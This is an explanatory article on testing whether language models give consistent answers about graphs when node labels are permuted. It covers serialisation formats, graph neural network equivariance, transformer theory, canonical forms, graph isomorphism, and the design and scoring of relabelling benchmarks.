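# Do language models understand graph structure? Evidence from relabelling the nodes

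## Graphs, node labels and invariance

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, and links between pairs of them, called edges. Molecules, road maps and friendship networks all have this form. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, take in and produce text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Since 2023, researchers have been giving these models graphs written out as text and asking, for example, whether a route joins two nodes, how many triangles the graph contains, or which node has the most neighbours.

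Writing down a graph requires giving each node a name or number. These node labels are arbitrary, so renaming every node while keeping every connection leaves the graph unchanged. A solver that works from the connections should give the same answer after the renaming, with the new names substituted if the answer names any nodes. Language models often fail to do this, and researchers use renaming to test what their answers depend on.

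### One ring, two edge lists

Take four nodes in a ring, the example that Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, use to illustrate graph formats. With the labels 0 to 3 in order around the ring, the edges are

0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3.

Now swap the labels 1 and 2 and leave the connections alone. The edges become

0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3.

Two of the four pairs are new, but the graph is still a ring of four nodes. A walk around it now passes 0, 2, 1, 3. Reassigning the labels like this is called a relabelling, or a permutation of the labels. Four labels have 24 permutations. Eight of them turn or flip the ring onto itself and reproduce the first list, and the other sixteen each give one of two further lists. Less symmetrical graphs have far more versions. A ten-node graph with no symmetry has 3,628,800 different edge lists, even if the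 writer always sorts the pairs.

Two graphs are isomorphic when relabelling the nodes of one can make it identical to the other. Formally, there must be a one-to-one matching φ between their nodes such that u and v share an edge in the first graph exactly when φ(u) and φ(v) share one in the second. For the two lists above, φ swaps 1 and 2 and leaves the other two nodes unchanged. A graph and its relabelled copy are always isomorphic, so experimenters can generate as many known isomorphic pairs as they need.

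Whether relabelling should change an answer depends on the question. "How many edges are there?" has the answer 4 for both lists, and a solver that always returns the same answer under relabelling is invariant. "Which node has no edge to node 0?" has the answer 2 for the first list and 1 for the second, which are the old and new labels of the same node. Here the solver should be equivariant, meaning that its answer changes only by translation into the new labels. Returning 2 both times would be wrong for the second list, where 0 and 2 are neighbours. If a question names nodes, the experimenter has to translate the question as well.

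A deterministic solver cannot always be strictly equivariant when a question has several right answers. In the first list, for example, 0-1-2 and 0-3-2 are both shortest paths from 0 to 2. Swapping the labels 1 and 3 leaves the sorted list, and so the whole prompt, unchanged. A deterministic solver that names a single path must then repeat its answer, but strict equivariance requires the other path. For such questions, a change of answer under relabelling need not be an error, so it makes more sense to check whether each answer is valid than whether the answers match.

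### From graph to text

The text that presents a graph to a model is its serialisation. Three formats are standard. An edge list gives the pairs of linked nodes, an adjacency list gives each node with its neighbours, and an adjacency matrix is a table with a 1 wherever the row's node and the column's node share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Here is the ring in all three, before and after the swap:

| Format | Original labels | Labels 1 and 2 swapped |
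|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 | 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3 |
| Adjacency list | 0: 1, 3; 1: 0, 2; 2: 1, 3; 3: 0, 2 | 0: 2, 3; 1: 2, 3; 2: 0, 1; 3: 0, 1 |
| Adjacency matrix (rows) | 0101; 1010; 0101; 1010 | 0011; 0011; 1100; 1100 |

All six entries describe the same graph, but they differ in more than one way. If an experiment changes several things at once, we cannot tell which of them changed the answer. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits a serialisation into three parts.

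The first part is node labelling, the choice of which node gets which number. The second part, called computational structure, covers the data structure (edge list, adjacency list or adjacency matrix) and the rule for ordering the edges, such as sorting or random shuffling. The third part, syntax, is the surface style. The same edge list can appear as an English sentence, as JSON (a common format for data exchange), or as Python code for a graph library such as NetworkX.

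The split matters because its parts affect the difficulty of the problem differently. A sorted adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours together, but a shuffled edge list can scatter them, so each look-up requires reading the whole list unless it is sorted first. An adjacency matrix for n nodes has n² entries, so a ring of 100 nodes takes 10,000 zeros and ones to represent 100 edges. Even a flawless procedure must do more work on some of these formats than on others, so Herbst and colleagues expect changes of computational structure to leave lasting gaps in performance. Changes of syntax add no graph work, though they can lengthen the text or favour a style common in a model's training data.

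Relabelling is the cleanest of the three because it doesn't change the number of steps in the algorithm, and a correct procedure would work equally well with any labels. If accuracy falls when the edges are out of order, the task may have become harder, but that can't explain a fall when only the labels have changed.

In practice, relabelling the nodes can break the rule for ordering the edges. Swapping 1 and 2 in place turns the ring's list into 0-2, 0-3, 2-1, 1-3, which is no longer sorted. Sorting it again can move edges to new positions in the text, so an experimenter has to decide whether to keep the list sorted or keep each edge in its original position.

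### Networks with a guarantee, and models without one

Some neural networks cannot fail a relabelling test. Graph neural networks, a family of models designed for graph data, take the adjacency matrix A as input instead of a text. A relabelling corresponds to a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and each column, and it turns A into PAPᵀ: the same table with its rows and columns rearranged in the same way. For a question about the whole graph, the network f satisfies

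f(PAPᵀ) = f(A),

which is invariance. For a question with one output per node it satisfies

f(PAPᵀ) = P f(A),

which is equivariance: the outputs are the same and change places along with their nodes. If the nodes carry data of their own, such as the type of an atom, those data must be rearranged by P too.

The guarantee comes from how the network computes. In the usual design, message passing, each node holds some numbers. At every step, it combines its neighbours' numbers by an operation that ignores order (a sum, a mean or a maximum) and uses the result to update its own numbers with a function that all nodes share. On the ring, suppose node 0 starts with the value 1 and the others with 0, and each node replaces its value with the sum of its neighbours' values. With the original labels, nodes 1 and 3 end up with 1. After the swap, the same two nodes end up with 1, but they are now labelled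 2 and 3. The total over the whole graph is 2 both times. Labels never enter the arithmetic, so the equations hold for any weights, including those of an untrained network.

Giving a neural network the matrix as input would not be enough to make its output independent of the node labels. An ordinary network that took the sixteen entries of the ring's matrix as one long row would multiply the entry in each position by a separate weight, so it would generally give different outputs for the two versions of the ring.

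*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021), which made this symmetry a general design principle, points out that invariant functions necessarily give identical outputs on isomorphic graphs. But identical outputs do not imply that two graphs are isomorphic, since a function that returns "no" for every graph is invariant yet uses none of their structure. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) notes more generally that symmetry determines which inputs a network must treat alike, but not which different inputs it can tell apart. The textbook chapter *Graphs* gives the standard example that message passing cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because in both graphs every node has two neighbours and all neighbourhoods look the same. A model that reasons about graph structure should therefore be invariant,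 but invariance is far from sufficient.

A language model has no such equations behind it. Its input is a sequence of tokens, made up of the task description T and the serialisation S(G, ℓ) of the graph G under a labelling ℓ. It produces each answer token y_t from a probability distribution that depends on all of the preceding text:

y_t ~ p( · | T, S(G, ℓ), y_<t),

where y_<t stands for the answer so far. A new labelling means a new string, and nothing in the design forces the distributions for the two strings to agree. The token for 1 and the token for 2 have separate learned representations. Order counts as well. Attention, the central operation of the transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models), by itself treats its inputs as an unordered collection, and designers add positional encodings precisely so that word order makes a difference, as *Graphs* explains. For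 ordinary prose this is indispensable. For a list of edges it lets in information that has no bearing on the graph.

Even without a guarantee of invariance, a large enough network could in principle learn to approximate an invariant function, but training data can reward something else. Herbst and colleagues give an extreme case in which the node that answers the question always has the highest number, so a model can score perfectly by naming the last node without using any edges. This is a shortcut, a regularity in labels, order or format that predicts the right answer without use of the structure. Relabelling the nodes can expose a shortcut that accuracy cannot reveal when the test data has the same regularity.

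### The question in testable form

Relabelling the nodes tests whether a model's answer depends only on the graph's connections or also on features of the text that have no structural meaning. An experimenter writes out one graph and one question under several labellings, keeping the format and the ordering rule fixed, then translates the answers back into common names and compares them. If the question has a single right answer and the model's answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong. Consistent answers can be all correct or all wrong, as the solver that always says "no" shows, so accuracy and consistency have to be interpreted together.

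The question goes back to the first graph benchmarks for language models. In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) built NLGraph, a set of 29,370 problems covering eight tasks, from finding cycles to computing maximum flow. The main model they tested, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, did much better than chance on the simple tasks, but they suspected that some of this success was spurious. In a random graph, nodes with many neighbours appear often in the text and are also more likely to be connected. A model could therefore guess whether two nodes are connected by counting how often the prompt mentions them.

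They wrote two sets of 120 problems to break that correlation. Questions in the "chain" set were about the two ends of a chain, which are connected although the text mentions each only once. Questions in the "clique" set were about nodes from two separate, dense clusters, which are not connected although the text mentions them often. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning steps, accuracy was 85% on ordinary problems, 41% on chains and 85% on cliques. With only an instruction to reason step by step, accuracy was 66% on ordinary problems, 93% on chains and 53% on cliques.

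Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relied on spurious correlations, but their results support a weaker claim. Counting mentions should hurt performance on both sets, and it did not do so in either of these conditions. Every chain problem has the answer "yes" and every clique problem the answer "no", so a bias towards "no" in the first condition and towards "yes" in the second would explain the pattern at least as well. Chains also require longer paths than most random graphs do. The special sets therefore changed the structure, the difficulty and the right answer together. Relabelling changes none of these, but it can fail to detect a model that counts mentions. An edge list mentions each node once per neighbour, and relabelling preserves that number, so such a model could still get a perfect score on a relabelling test.

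*ALPINE* (2024), a theoretical study of planning in language models, describes GPT4Graph and NLGraph as the early test frameworks and notes that the choice of prompt and format significantly affected performance in both. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) mainly varied how the graph was worded, including the kind of name given to nodes.

The 2023 scores are out of date as a measure of ability. On NLGraph's hard connectivity problems, text-davinci-003 scored between 63% and 83%, depending on the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 99% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 96% for DeepSeek R1, both trained to reason at length before answering. They also required the full path instead of a yes or no. But they calculate that these graphs are so densely connected that a search outward from the starting node needs, on average, fewer than two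 rounds to determine the next step.

Models are still less accurate on larger graphs. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark built from real-world graphs, the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol and three Gemini models fell from 69–88% to 43–67% as the size of the graph component rose from 100 to 250. On the benchmark's deeper yes-or-no questions about whether one node can be reached from another, most of the models defaulted to a single answer. Both GPT-5.6 models answered "no" almost every time, so they did no better than guessing, but a test that only relabelled the nodes would have scored them as almost perfectly consistent.

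## What theory says about transformers and relabelled graphs

Nearly all large language models are decoder-only transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens and compute each token from the ones before it. Relabelling a graph changes the input sequence, which can affect the answer through the token embeddings, the positions and the attention weights.

An embedding is the vector that the network has learned for a token. The network combines it with information about the token's position, and attention layers then mix the resulting vectors. For tokens i and j with vectors x_i and x_j, a layer computes the score

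z_ij = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d,

where W_Q and W_K are learned matrices and d is the length of the two vectors in the product. A function called softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i's new vector is the average of the vectors x_j W_V under those weights, with W_V a third learned matrix. A causal mask sets the weight to zero whenever j comes after i, so each token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens.

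In the four-node ring from earlier, with the edge list 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3, swapping the labels 1 and 2 turns the first edge into 0-2. The edge's last token now has a different embedding, which changes every attention score that involves that token and, through the weighted averages, the vectors in later layers. Swapping 0 and 1 in the original list instead, then sorting again, gives 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-3. The old edge 0-3 is now 1-3 and has moved from second place to third, so the causal mask lets it draw on 0-2, formerly 1-2, which used to come after it.

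### What a transformer can still compute

None of this prevents a transformer from computing an invariant function. Suppose the task is to count the edges in a list where each edge is written with one hyphen. An attention head at the end of the prompt could put equal weight on every hyphen and on the marker that opens the text, and almost none elsewhere. With m edges, the opening marker then gets a weight close to 1/(m+1), which is 1/5 for the ring under all 24 labellings. Later layers can turn that weight into the answer 4. The same architecture with different weights could instead add up the labels.

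Any invariance to relabelling in a transformer therefore comes from its learned weights, not its architecture. Herbst and colleagues note that even where a network could approximate an invariant function, doing so may require an infeasible amount of computation or number of training examples. Approximate invariance also doesn't guarantee the same answer for every labelling. If two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny difference between labellings is enough to change which one is more probable.

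### Undoing a known permutation

One way to make an answer independent of order is to put the input into a standard order first. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, studied an easy version of this task, in which the network receives both the shuffled sequence and the permutation that shuffled it. Write the original sequence as a matrix Y with one row per item. The input is a permutation matrix P followed by the shuffled rows Y_P = PY, and the target is

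Y = P⁻¹Y_P = PᵀY_P.

Mathematically, this takes a single matrix multiplication. Their network is a simplified decoder-only transformer with a causal mask and any number of attention layers. It omits the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers have between attention layers, and it uses a simple positional encoding. They proved that for every choice of weights and every P that changes the order, there is some Y that the network fails to reproduce in any block of its internal rows.

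A sequence of three items shows why. The original is A, B, C and the shuffled version is C, A, B. The input has six rows, three for the permutation and then C, A and B. The network has to produce A, B, C in three consecutive rows, and the latest ones available are rows 4 to 6, so A must appear in row 4 or earlier. But A enters the network in row 5, and the mask stops information from reaching earlier rows. Extra layers don't help, because they all have the same mask. The same argument applies to every permutation except the trivial one, because each requires moving some item from a later row to an earlier one.

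The task becomes possible without the causal mask, and two layers are enough. One layer copies P alongside the shuffled rows, and the other uses Pᵀ as its attention weights to compute PᵀY_P. Alur and colleagues also trained the network with and without the mask on sequences of ten rows. The mean squared error stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing, with the mask and fell to about 0.00015 without it.

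Keeping the mask and adding blank "scratch" tokens after the input also works if there is an all-zero token at the start. The scratch rows come after the data, so they can receive information from all of it, and two layers are again enough. The proof gives explicit weights for this case, which shows that a solution exists but not that training would find it.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it limits where the reordered sequence can appear, not what the network can compute. Adding feed-forward blocks would not lift the limit, since they act on each token separately. But a full language model writes its answer after the prompt, so it can draw on the whole input. If it writes out a reordered edge list before answering, it adds the later rows that the network in the proof lacks. Alur and colleagues conjecture that these extra rows may partly explain why intermediate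 steps help language models, even when the intermediate tokens carry no meaning, but they did not test this on a language model.

This task also differs greatly from handling relabelled graphs. With relabelled graphs, the model isn't given the permutation that produced the labels. A relabelled adjacency matrix PAPᵀ has its columns rearranged as well as its rows, so restoring the rows alone doesn't recover A. Restoring a standard order is also sufficient for invariance but not necessary, as the hyphen counter shows.

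### Set-LLM and the order of a list

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, also removed the causal mask, as one step in adapting existing decoder-only models so that the order of the items in a set cannot affect the output. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options form the set, but suggest that it could also handle a graph written as a set of edges.

The method first sets every token's position to zero. A network can still reconstruct the token order from the causal mask alone, so the method also replaces that mask with one that lets all prompt tokens attend to each other. Answer tokens still attend only to the prompt and to earlier answer tokens. At this point the model ignores all order in the prompt, including the order of words in a sentence.

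The other two changes restore token order where it matters, in ordinary text and within each item of a set. Set position encoding numbers the tokens of ordinary text consecutively but starts every item of a set at the same number. If an edge list starts at position 6, every edge has one label at position 6, its hyphen at 7 and the other label at 8. The set mask blocks attention between tokens in different items of the same set.

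Graphs show clearly why the set mask is necessary. Here are a ring of six nodes and a pair of triangles:

- 0-1, 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 5-0
- 0-1, 1-2, 2-0, 3-4, 4-5, 5-3

In both lists, each of the six labels occurs once before a hyphen and once after one. With set positions but no set mask, the two prompts therefore contain the same tokens at the same positions, and the model cannot tell which labels share an edge. With the set mask, a label can attend directly to the other label in its edge but not to labels in other edges, so the model produces different vectors for the two graphs.

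The proof follows the matrices through one attention layer. Let Q be the permutation matrix that describes how the tokens move when the edges change places. Every token keeps its content and its set position, so the matrix of token vectors changes from X to QX. The scores Z and the mask M become QZQᵀ and QMQᵀ, and the attention weights H therefore become QHQᵀ. The output of the layer is

QHQᵀ · QX · W_V = Q(HXW_V),

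because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. These are the old output vectors in a new order, and the same holds for every further layer. An answer token takes a weighted average over all of them, which does not depend on their order. In practice, computers round sums slightly differently when the terms change places, so Egressy and Stühmer evaluated their models at 32-bit precision and then found no inconsistencies.

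The guarantee did not reduce accuracy in their tests. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The ordinary version scored 55.2% on average across all orders of the answer options, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 57.8% on both measures.

For graphs, the theorem covers the order of the edges but not the names of the nodes. The proof requires each token to keep its content when it moves, and relabelling changes the content. For example, relabelling can turn the edge list 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 into 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3. No reordering can do this, because the edge 0-1 does not occur in the second list. The model receives different tokens with different embeddings, so the theorem does not apply. It also doesn't cover writing 2-1 for 1-2, because each edge in the set is itself an ordered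 sequence.

Deleting the names would not solve the problem, because if every label became the same token, the ring would turn into four identical edges that no longer describe a ring. A solver needs to know which labels match, but not what they are. An adjacency matrix provides this information through its rows and columns, while an edge list provides it only through the names.

### Canonical forms and voting

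Invariance can also be added without changing the model, for example by computing a canonical form of the graph before writing the prompt. A canonical form uses a standard labelling that depends only on the graph's structure, so isomorphic graphs produce identical text. The crudest method writes the sorted edge list under every labelling and keeps the one that comes first alphabetically. The four-node ring has three possible lists, and the first is 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-3. If the question names a node, the procedure has to mark that node and treat the mark as part of the structure. If the answer names a node, a program has to translate it back to the original label.

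The model then needs only one run per question. Its input is the same string for every labelling, so its answers have the same probabilities, even if it reasons badly about graphs. The extra computation goes into finding the canonical form. Trying every labelling takes n! attempts for n nodes, although practical programs avoid most of that search. Canonical forms are useless for testing whether a model can tell if two graphs are isomorphic, because the model would only have to check whether two strings are the same.

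The alternative is to ask the model about many labellings and combine the answers. For a question whose answer should be invariant, the average probability of an answer y is

p̄(y) = (1/n!) Σ_ℓ p(y | T, S(G, ℓ)),

where the sum runs over all labellings ℓ, and T and S(G, ℓ) are the task description and the serialisation as before. Starting from a relabelled copy changes only the order of the terms. Taking a majority vote works in the same way, as long as a program first translates any node names in the answers into common names.

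Egressy and Stühmer compared Set-LLM with such a vote. On ARC-Challenge, the vote raised the ordinary model's score from 55.2% to 58.9%, but it required running the model on all 24 orders of the four options. A ten-node graph without symmetry would require 3,628,800 runs. Voting over a random sample of labellings is feasible, but it is only approximately invariant, and it can't correct a mistake that the model makes under most labellings.

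A small sample can also miss the worst cases. In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on every order of two to six worked examples in a prompt. On one dataset, more than 50% of the test items had at least one order that cut the score to half its average or less, and on another dataset more than 80% did. They varied the order of examples, not node names, but n examples or n node names can be arranged in n! ways, which leaves plenty of room for rare failures.

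### How hard is graph isomorphism?

Anyone who can compute canonical forms can decide whether two graphs are isomorphic by comparing their forms. This problem, called graph isomorphism, is in the class NP because a proposed matching between the nodes is easy to check. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time, or proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest in NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection (2026)*, a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, 2026, and none of their titles indicates an answer to either question.

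The best general bound for graph isomorphism comes from an algorithm that László Babai, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, announced in 2015. For graphs with n nodes, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, exp((log n)^c) for some constant c. That grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the previous bound, exp(O(√(n log n))). The mathematician Harald Helfgott found an error in the proof, Babai repaired it, and Helfgott confirmed the repair in January 2017 (Quanta Magazine, 2017). Babai extended the bound to canonical forms in 2019.

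These bounds describe the worst case. A much simpler method called colour refinement, or the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, settles most small random graphs. It starts by giving all nodes the same colour. In every round, each node v gets a new colour that records its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours:

c_{t+1}(v) = ( c_t(v), {{ c_t(u) : u is a neighbour of v }} ).

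The double braces mean that repeated colours count but order does not. The process stops when a round does not distinguish any more nodes. It does not use node labels.

One example is a graph with a central node and three attached chains of one, two and three nodes. After one round, each node's colour shows how many neighbours it has, so the centre has its own colour and the three end nodes share one. The second round separates the end of the one-node chain, because its neighbour is the centre. It also gives different colours to the nodes next to the other two ends, so the third round separates those ends. All seven nodes then have different colours.

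If the procedure is run on two graphs and some colour occurs more often in one than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic. If the colour counts agree and no colour occurs twice within a graph, matching the nodes by colour gives the isomorphism. In that case, sorting the nodes by colour gives a canonical form without search.

Random graphs are easy because their nodes differ so much. With 20 nodes and each possible edge present with probability one half, the number of neighbours typically ranges from about 5 to 14. Several nodes will have the same number, but the next round compares the neighbour counts of all their neighbours, and these seldom match. As such graphs grow, the probability that any tie remains goes to zero. Ties are common in sparser graphs, but many are harmless. For example, two nodes whose only neighbour is the same node can be swapped without changing the graph.

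Colour refinement cannot tell some very regular graphs apart, such as the ring of six nodes and the two triangles. Message passing in graph neural networks is a numerical version of the same update, so it cannot tell them apart either. A benchmark of random graphs will rarely contain such pairs, so a model could do well on it by comparing how many neighbours the nodes have, without searching for a matching between the two graphs' nodes.

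### Equal work under any labels

Herbst and colleagues argue that relabelling a graph's nodes leaves the computational work unchanged, provided the original labels or positions contained no clues. Colour refinement, for example, takes the same number of rounds and comparisons whatever the nodes are called.

Shuffling the edges can add work. One of Herbst and colleagues' example prompts asks for a shortest path in a graph with 19 nodes and 33 edges. Looking up every node's neighbours once in a sorted adjacency list means reading 66 entries, two for each edge. In a shuffled edge list, the same look-ups take 627 edge readings, 33 for each node, unless the solver sorts the list first. Each extra step is another chance for error, so the fall in accuracy they found when they shuffled edge lists is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

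The argument needs qualifying for sorted edge lists, which group each edge only under its lower-numbered end. In a star graph with five nodes, one central node is linked to the four others. If the centre is labelled 0, the list is 0-1, 0-2, 0-3, 0-4, and all of the centre's edges are grouped under its label. If the centre is labelled 4, the list is 0-4, 1-4, 2-4, 3-4. No edge starts with the centre's label, so finding its neighbours means checking the second label of every edge.

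In general, an edge starts with a node's label only if the neighbour's label is higher, so a single relabelling can make a particular look-up easier or harder. These differences average out over many random labellings, and they largely disappear in an adjacency list, which lists all of a node's neighbours in one entry.

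## How relabelling tests are built and scored

A relabelling test needs a graph, a question with a known answer, and a program that can rewrite both. Take a graph with the edges

0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-3, 2-4

and the question "Which neighbour of node 0 has the most neighbours?" Node 0 has two neighbours, nodes 1 and 2. Node 1 has two neighbours of its own and node 2 has three, so the answer is 2.

### Building a relabelled copy

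The program first draws a random permutation π of the labels, for example

0→3, 1→4, 2→1, 3→0, 4→2.

Replacing every label in place gives 3-4, 3-1, 4-0, 1-0, 1-2. These pairs are out of order, and some of them start with the higher number, so the program writes the lower label first in each pair and sorts the list:

0-1, 0-4, 1-2, 1-3, 3-4.

The question also needs translating, so it now asks about the neighbours of node 3, and the correct answer is π(2) = 1. When the model replies, the program applies the inverse permutation. A reply of 1 becomes π⁻¹(1) = 2, which matches the original answer. A reply of 2 becomes 4, which is wrong, although comparing the untranslated reply with the original answer would count it as right.

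The edges of the original graph should be sorted by the same rule as those of its relabelled copies, so that only the labels differ. Herbst and colleagues drew ten random labellings for each test graph in Erdős, a benchmark with many kinds of graph question, and sorted the edges of every copy. But they compared accuracy on these copies with accuracy on the original text, where the edges follow a breadth-first search (a search that visits a starting node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours). The comparison therefore changes the order of the edges as well as the labels. Sorting alone made little difference overall, but it raised the accuracy of Qwen-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 60% to 78% at counting edges.

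On a symmetrical graph, a new labelling can reproduce the original text exactly, so it doesn't test anything. Eight of the 24 labellings of a four-node ring do this. Counting these copies would inflate a model's consistency score, so the program should discard any copy whose whole prompt matches an earlier one.

The number of labellings tested per graph limits what a test can show. If a model fails on 5% of a graph's labellings, ten random draws have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing every failure. Ten labellings are enough to estimate average behaviour over many graphs, but not to show that a model is reliable on any particular graph.

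### When the correct answer depends on the labels

Some questions have several valid answers, and benchmark designers often add a rule to pick one. A breadth-first search, for example, can visit a node's neighbours in any order. A common rule is to visit the lowest-numbered neighbour first.

On the original example graph, a search from node 0 under this rule gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which π translates to 3, 4, 1, 0, 2. But applying the rule to the relabelled graph gives 3, 1, 4, 0, 2, because node 3 has the neighbours 1 and 4, and 1 is the lower number. Both of these are valid breadth-first searches of the relabelled graph, but only the second follows the rule, so the rule makes the correct answer depend on the labels.

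An experimenter who translates the old answer will therefore mark a correct reply as wrong. Recomputing the answer for each labelling fixes this, but it doesn't make the replies comparable. A perfect solver's two replies, translated back to the original labels, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 2, 1, 3, 4, so a test that checks whether the replies match would score this solver as inconsistent.

*GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind in GRIT, a benchmark that presents the same graphs with four kinds of node name. A reply is correct only if it matches the stored answer exactly. The paper describes the search as visiting neighbours in "lexicographical order", but its example puts node 2 before node 10, which is numerical order. Sorting the labels as text would put 10 first. If a node has both 2 and 10 as unvisited neighbours, the two orders require different answers. Replacing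 numbers with words can change the required order again, even though the graph stays the same.

As with shortest paths, the simplest solution is to accept any valid answer. Another is to ask for a number that doesn't depend on the labels. GRIT does this in some of its other tasks, such as finding the fewest colours needed to colour a graph so that no two neighbouring nodes have the same colour.

An exact algorithm can also check the test. The experimenter runs the algorithm on the original graph and every relabelled copy, then translates its answers back to the original labels. If the answers differ, either the relabelling program has failed to translate something or the question has more than one valid answer.

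### Separating the effect of labels from noise

A language model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, because it usually draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

Herbst and colleagues ran their relabelling tests at temperature 0. They also compared their results on the original graphs with published results for the same four models at temperature 0.06. Each model's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but the gap reached 15 points on some individual tasks. Separate teams ran the two evaluations, so temperature may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a gap of a few points on one task is weak evidence that labels affect accuracy unless the experimenter knows how much the score varies without relabelling.

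The direct control is to repeat the identical prompt. de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, include the unchanged problem among eight versions of each of 19 science and mathematics problems, as a baseline for random variation. For a graph question, one can measure how often pairs of replies disagree:

excess disagreement = D_labels − D_repeat.

D_repeat is the share of reply pairs that disagree when both replies come from the same prompt. D_labels is the share that disagree when the two replies come from prompts with different labellings, after translating the replies into the same labels.

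Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and has a 90% chance of being right each time, whatever the labels. Two replies to the same question disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. This is the same with and without relabelling, so the excess disagreement due to relabelling is zero, even though the model is unreliable.

Temperature 0 removes the randomness of sampling, but when a model is nearly tied between two answers, relabelling can still change which one it gives. Several runs at a higher temperature show how often the model gives each answer under each labelling, so they can distinguish a small change in preference from a large one, which a single run can't.

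### Changes in accuracy

The simplest score is the change in mean accuracy,

ΔA = A_relabelled − A_original.

The change in accuracy after relabelling shows whether the original labels made the questions easier or harder than random labels do. A large fall suggests that the model used a pattern in the original labels. But a change near zero doesn't show that the answers stayed the same, because gains on some graphs can cancel losses on others.

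In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) gave language models code that describes a circuit and asked for assertions, which are formal statements of how the circuit should behave. In one test, a program replaced the names in 40 pieces of code with neutral ones such as id_000, then changed the names in the models' output back to the originals before scoring. The accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, an open model for writing code, rose from 159 of 295 assertions (53.9%) to 188 (63.7%). The model gained 60 correct assertions but lost 31 of the 159 it had previously got right.

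The share of correct answers lost makes this visible. With B answers right before the change and L of those wrong afterwards, it is

L / B = 31 / 159 = 19.5%.

This measure leaves out the gains. The flip rate includes them and is (L + G) / M, where G is the number of gains and M is the number of items. Here it was 91/295, or 30.8%.

Neither number is easy to interpret alone, because a less accurate model will lose more answers by chance. After the renaming, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite got 36% of the assertions wrong. If its results before and after had been unrelated, it would have lost about 36% of its correct answers. It lost only 19.5%, so much of its success carried over. Formatting can also cause losses. Aditi inspected 30 lost assertions by hand and found that two came from a failure to follow the required output format.

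The 295 assertions come from only 40 pieces of code, so they are not independent observations. Aditi therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole pieces of code. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy ran from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so the rise may be due to chance. Graph experiments need the same precaution. Results from ten labellings of one graph are related, so the experimenter should resample whole graphs rather than individual answers.

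### Spread and variance

For questions with numerical answers, Herbst and colleagues measured how far the answers spread across labellings. If a_ij is the model's answer for graph i under labelling j, the normalised spread over N graphs is

S = (1/N) Σ_i (max_j a_ij − min_j a_ij) / R,

where R is the range of answers for the task. Dividing by R makes it possible to average over tasks with small and large numbers.

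A model that answers "5" to every question gets a spread of zero, the best possible score, because its maximum and minimum are both 5 on every graph. The measure also depends only on the two most extreme answers. If the range is 50, nine answers of 7 and one of 27 give a spread of 0.4, and so do five of each. Adding labellings can raise the spread but never lower it, so only experiments with the same number of labellings are comparable.

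Another option is the variance of accuracy across labellings. With A_j as the accuracy under labelling j, A as the mean and k labellings, it is

V = (1/k) Σ_j (A_j − A)².

Yuan and colleagues trained GRAIN, a model that extracts graphs from text and passes them to graph algorithms, and report that its accuracy has a variance of 4.64 × 10⁻⁵ across naming schemes. The number looks tiny partly because variance is in squared units. If accuracy is written as a fraction, the standard deviation is 0.0068, or about 0.7 percentage points.

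This variance makes sense for naming schemes, because "random numbers" or "words" means the same thing for every graph. With random permutations, the third labelling of one graph has nothing in common with the third labelling of another, so each A_j is the average of an arbitrary group of answers. Many individual answers can change while these averages stay close to each other.

Calculating the variance separately for each graph avoids that problem. If p_i is the share of labellings under which the model gets graph i right, the variance of its right-or-wrong results is p_i(1 − p_i). Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, use the square root of this quantity,

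IG_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)),

and call it the Invariance Gap. They developed it for a test of whether models judge mathematical statements in the same way after rewording, but the formula applies equally to relabelled graphs. It is highest, at 0.5, when half of the answers are right. It is zero when all are right and also when all are wrong.

### Consistency in every version

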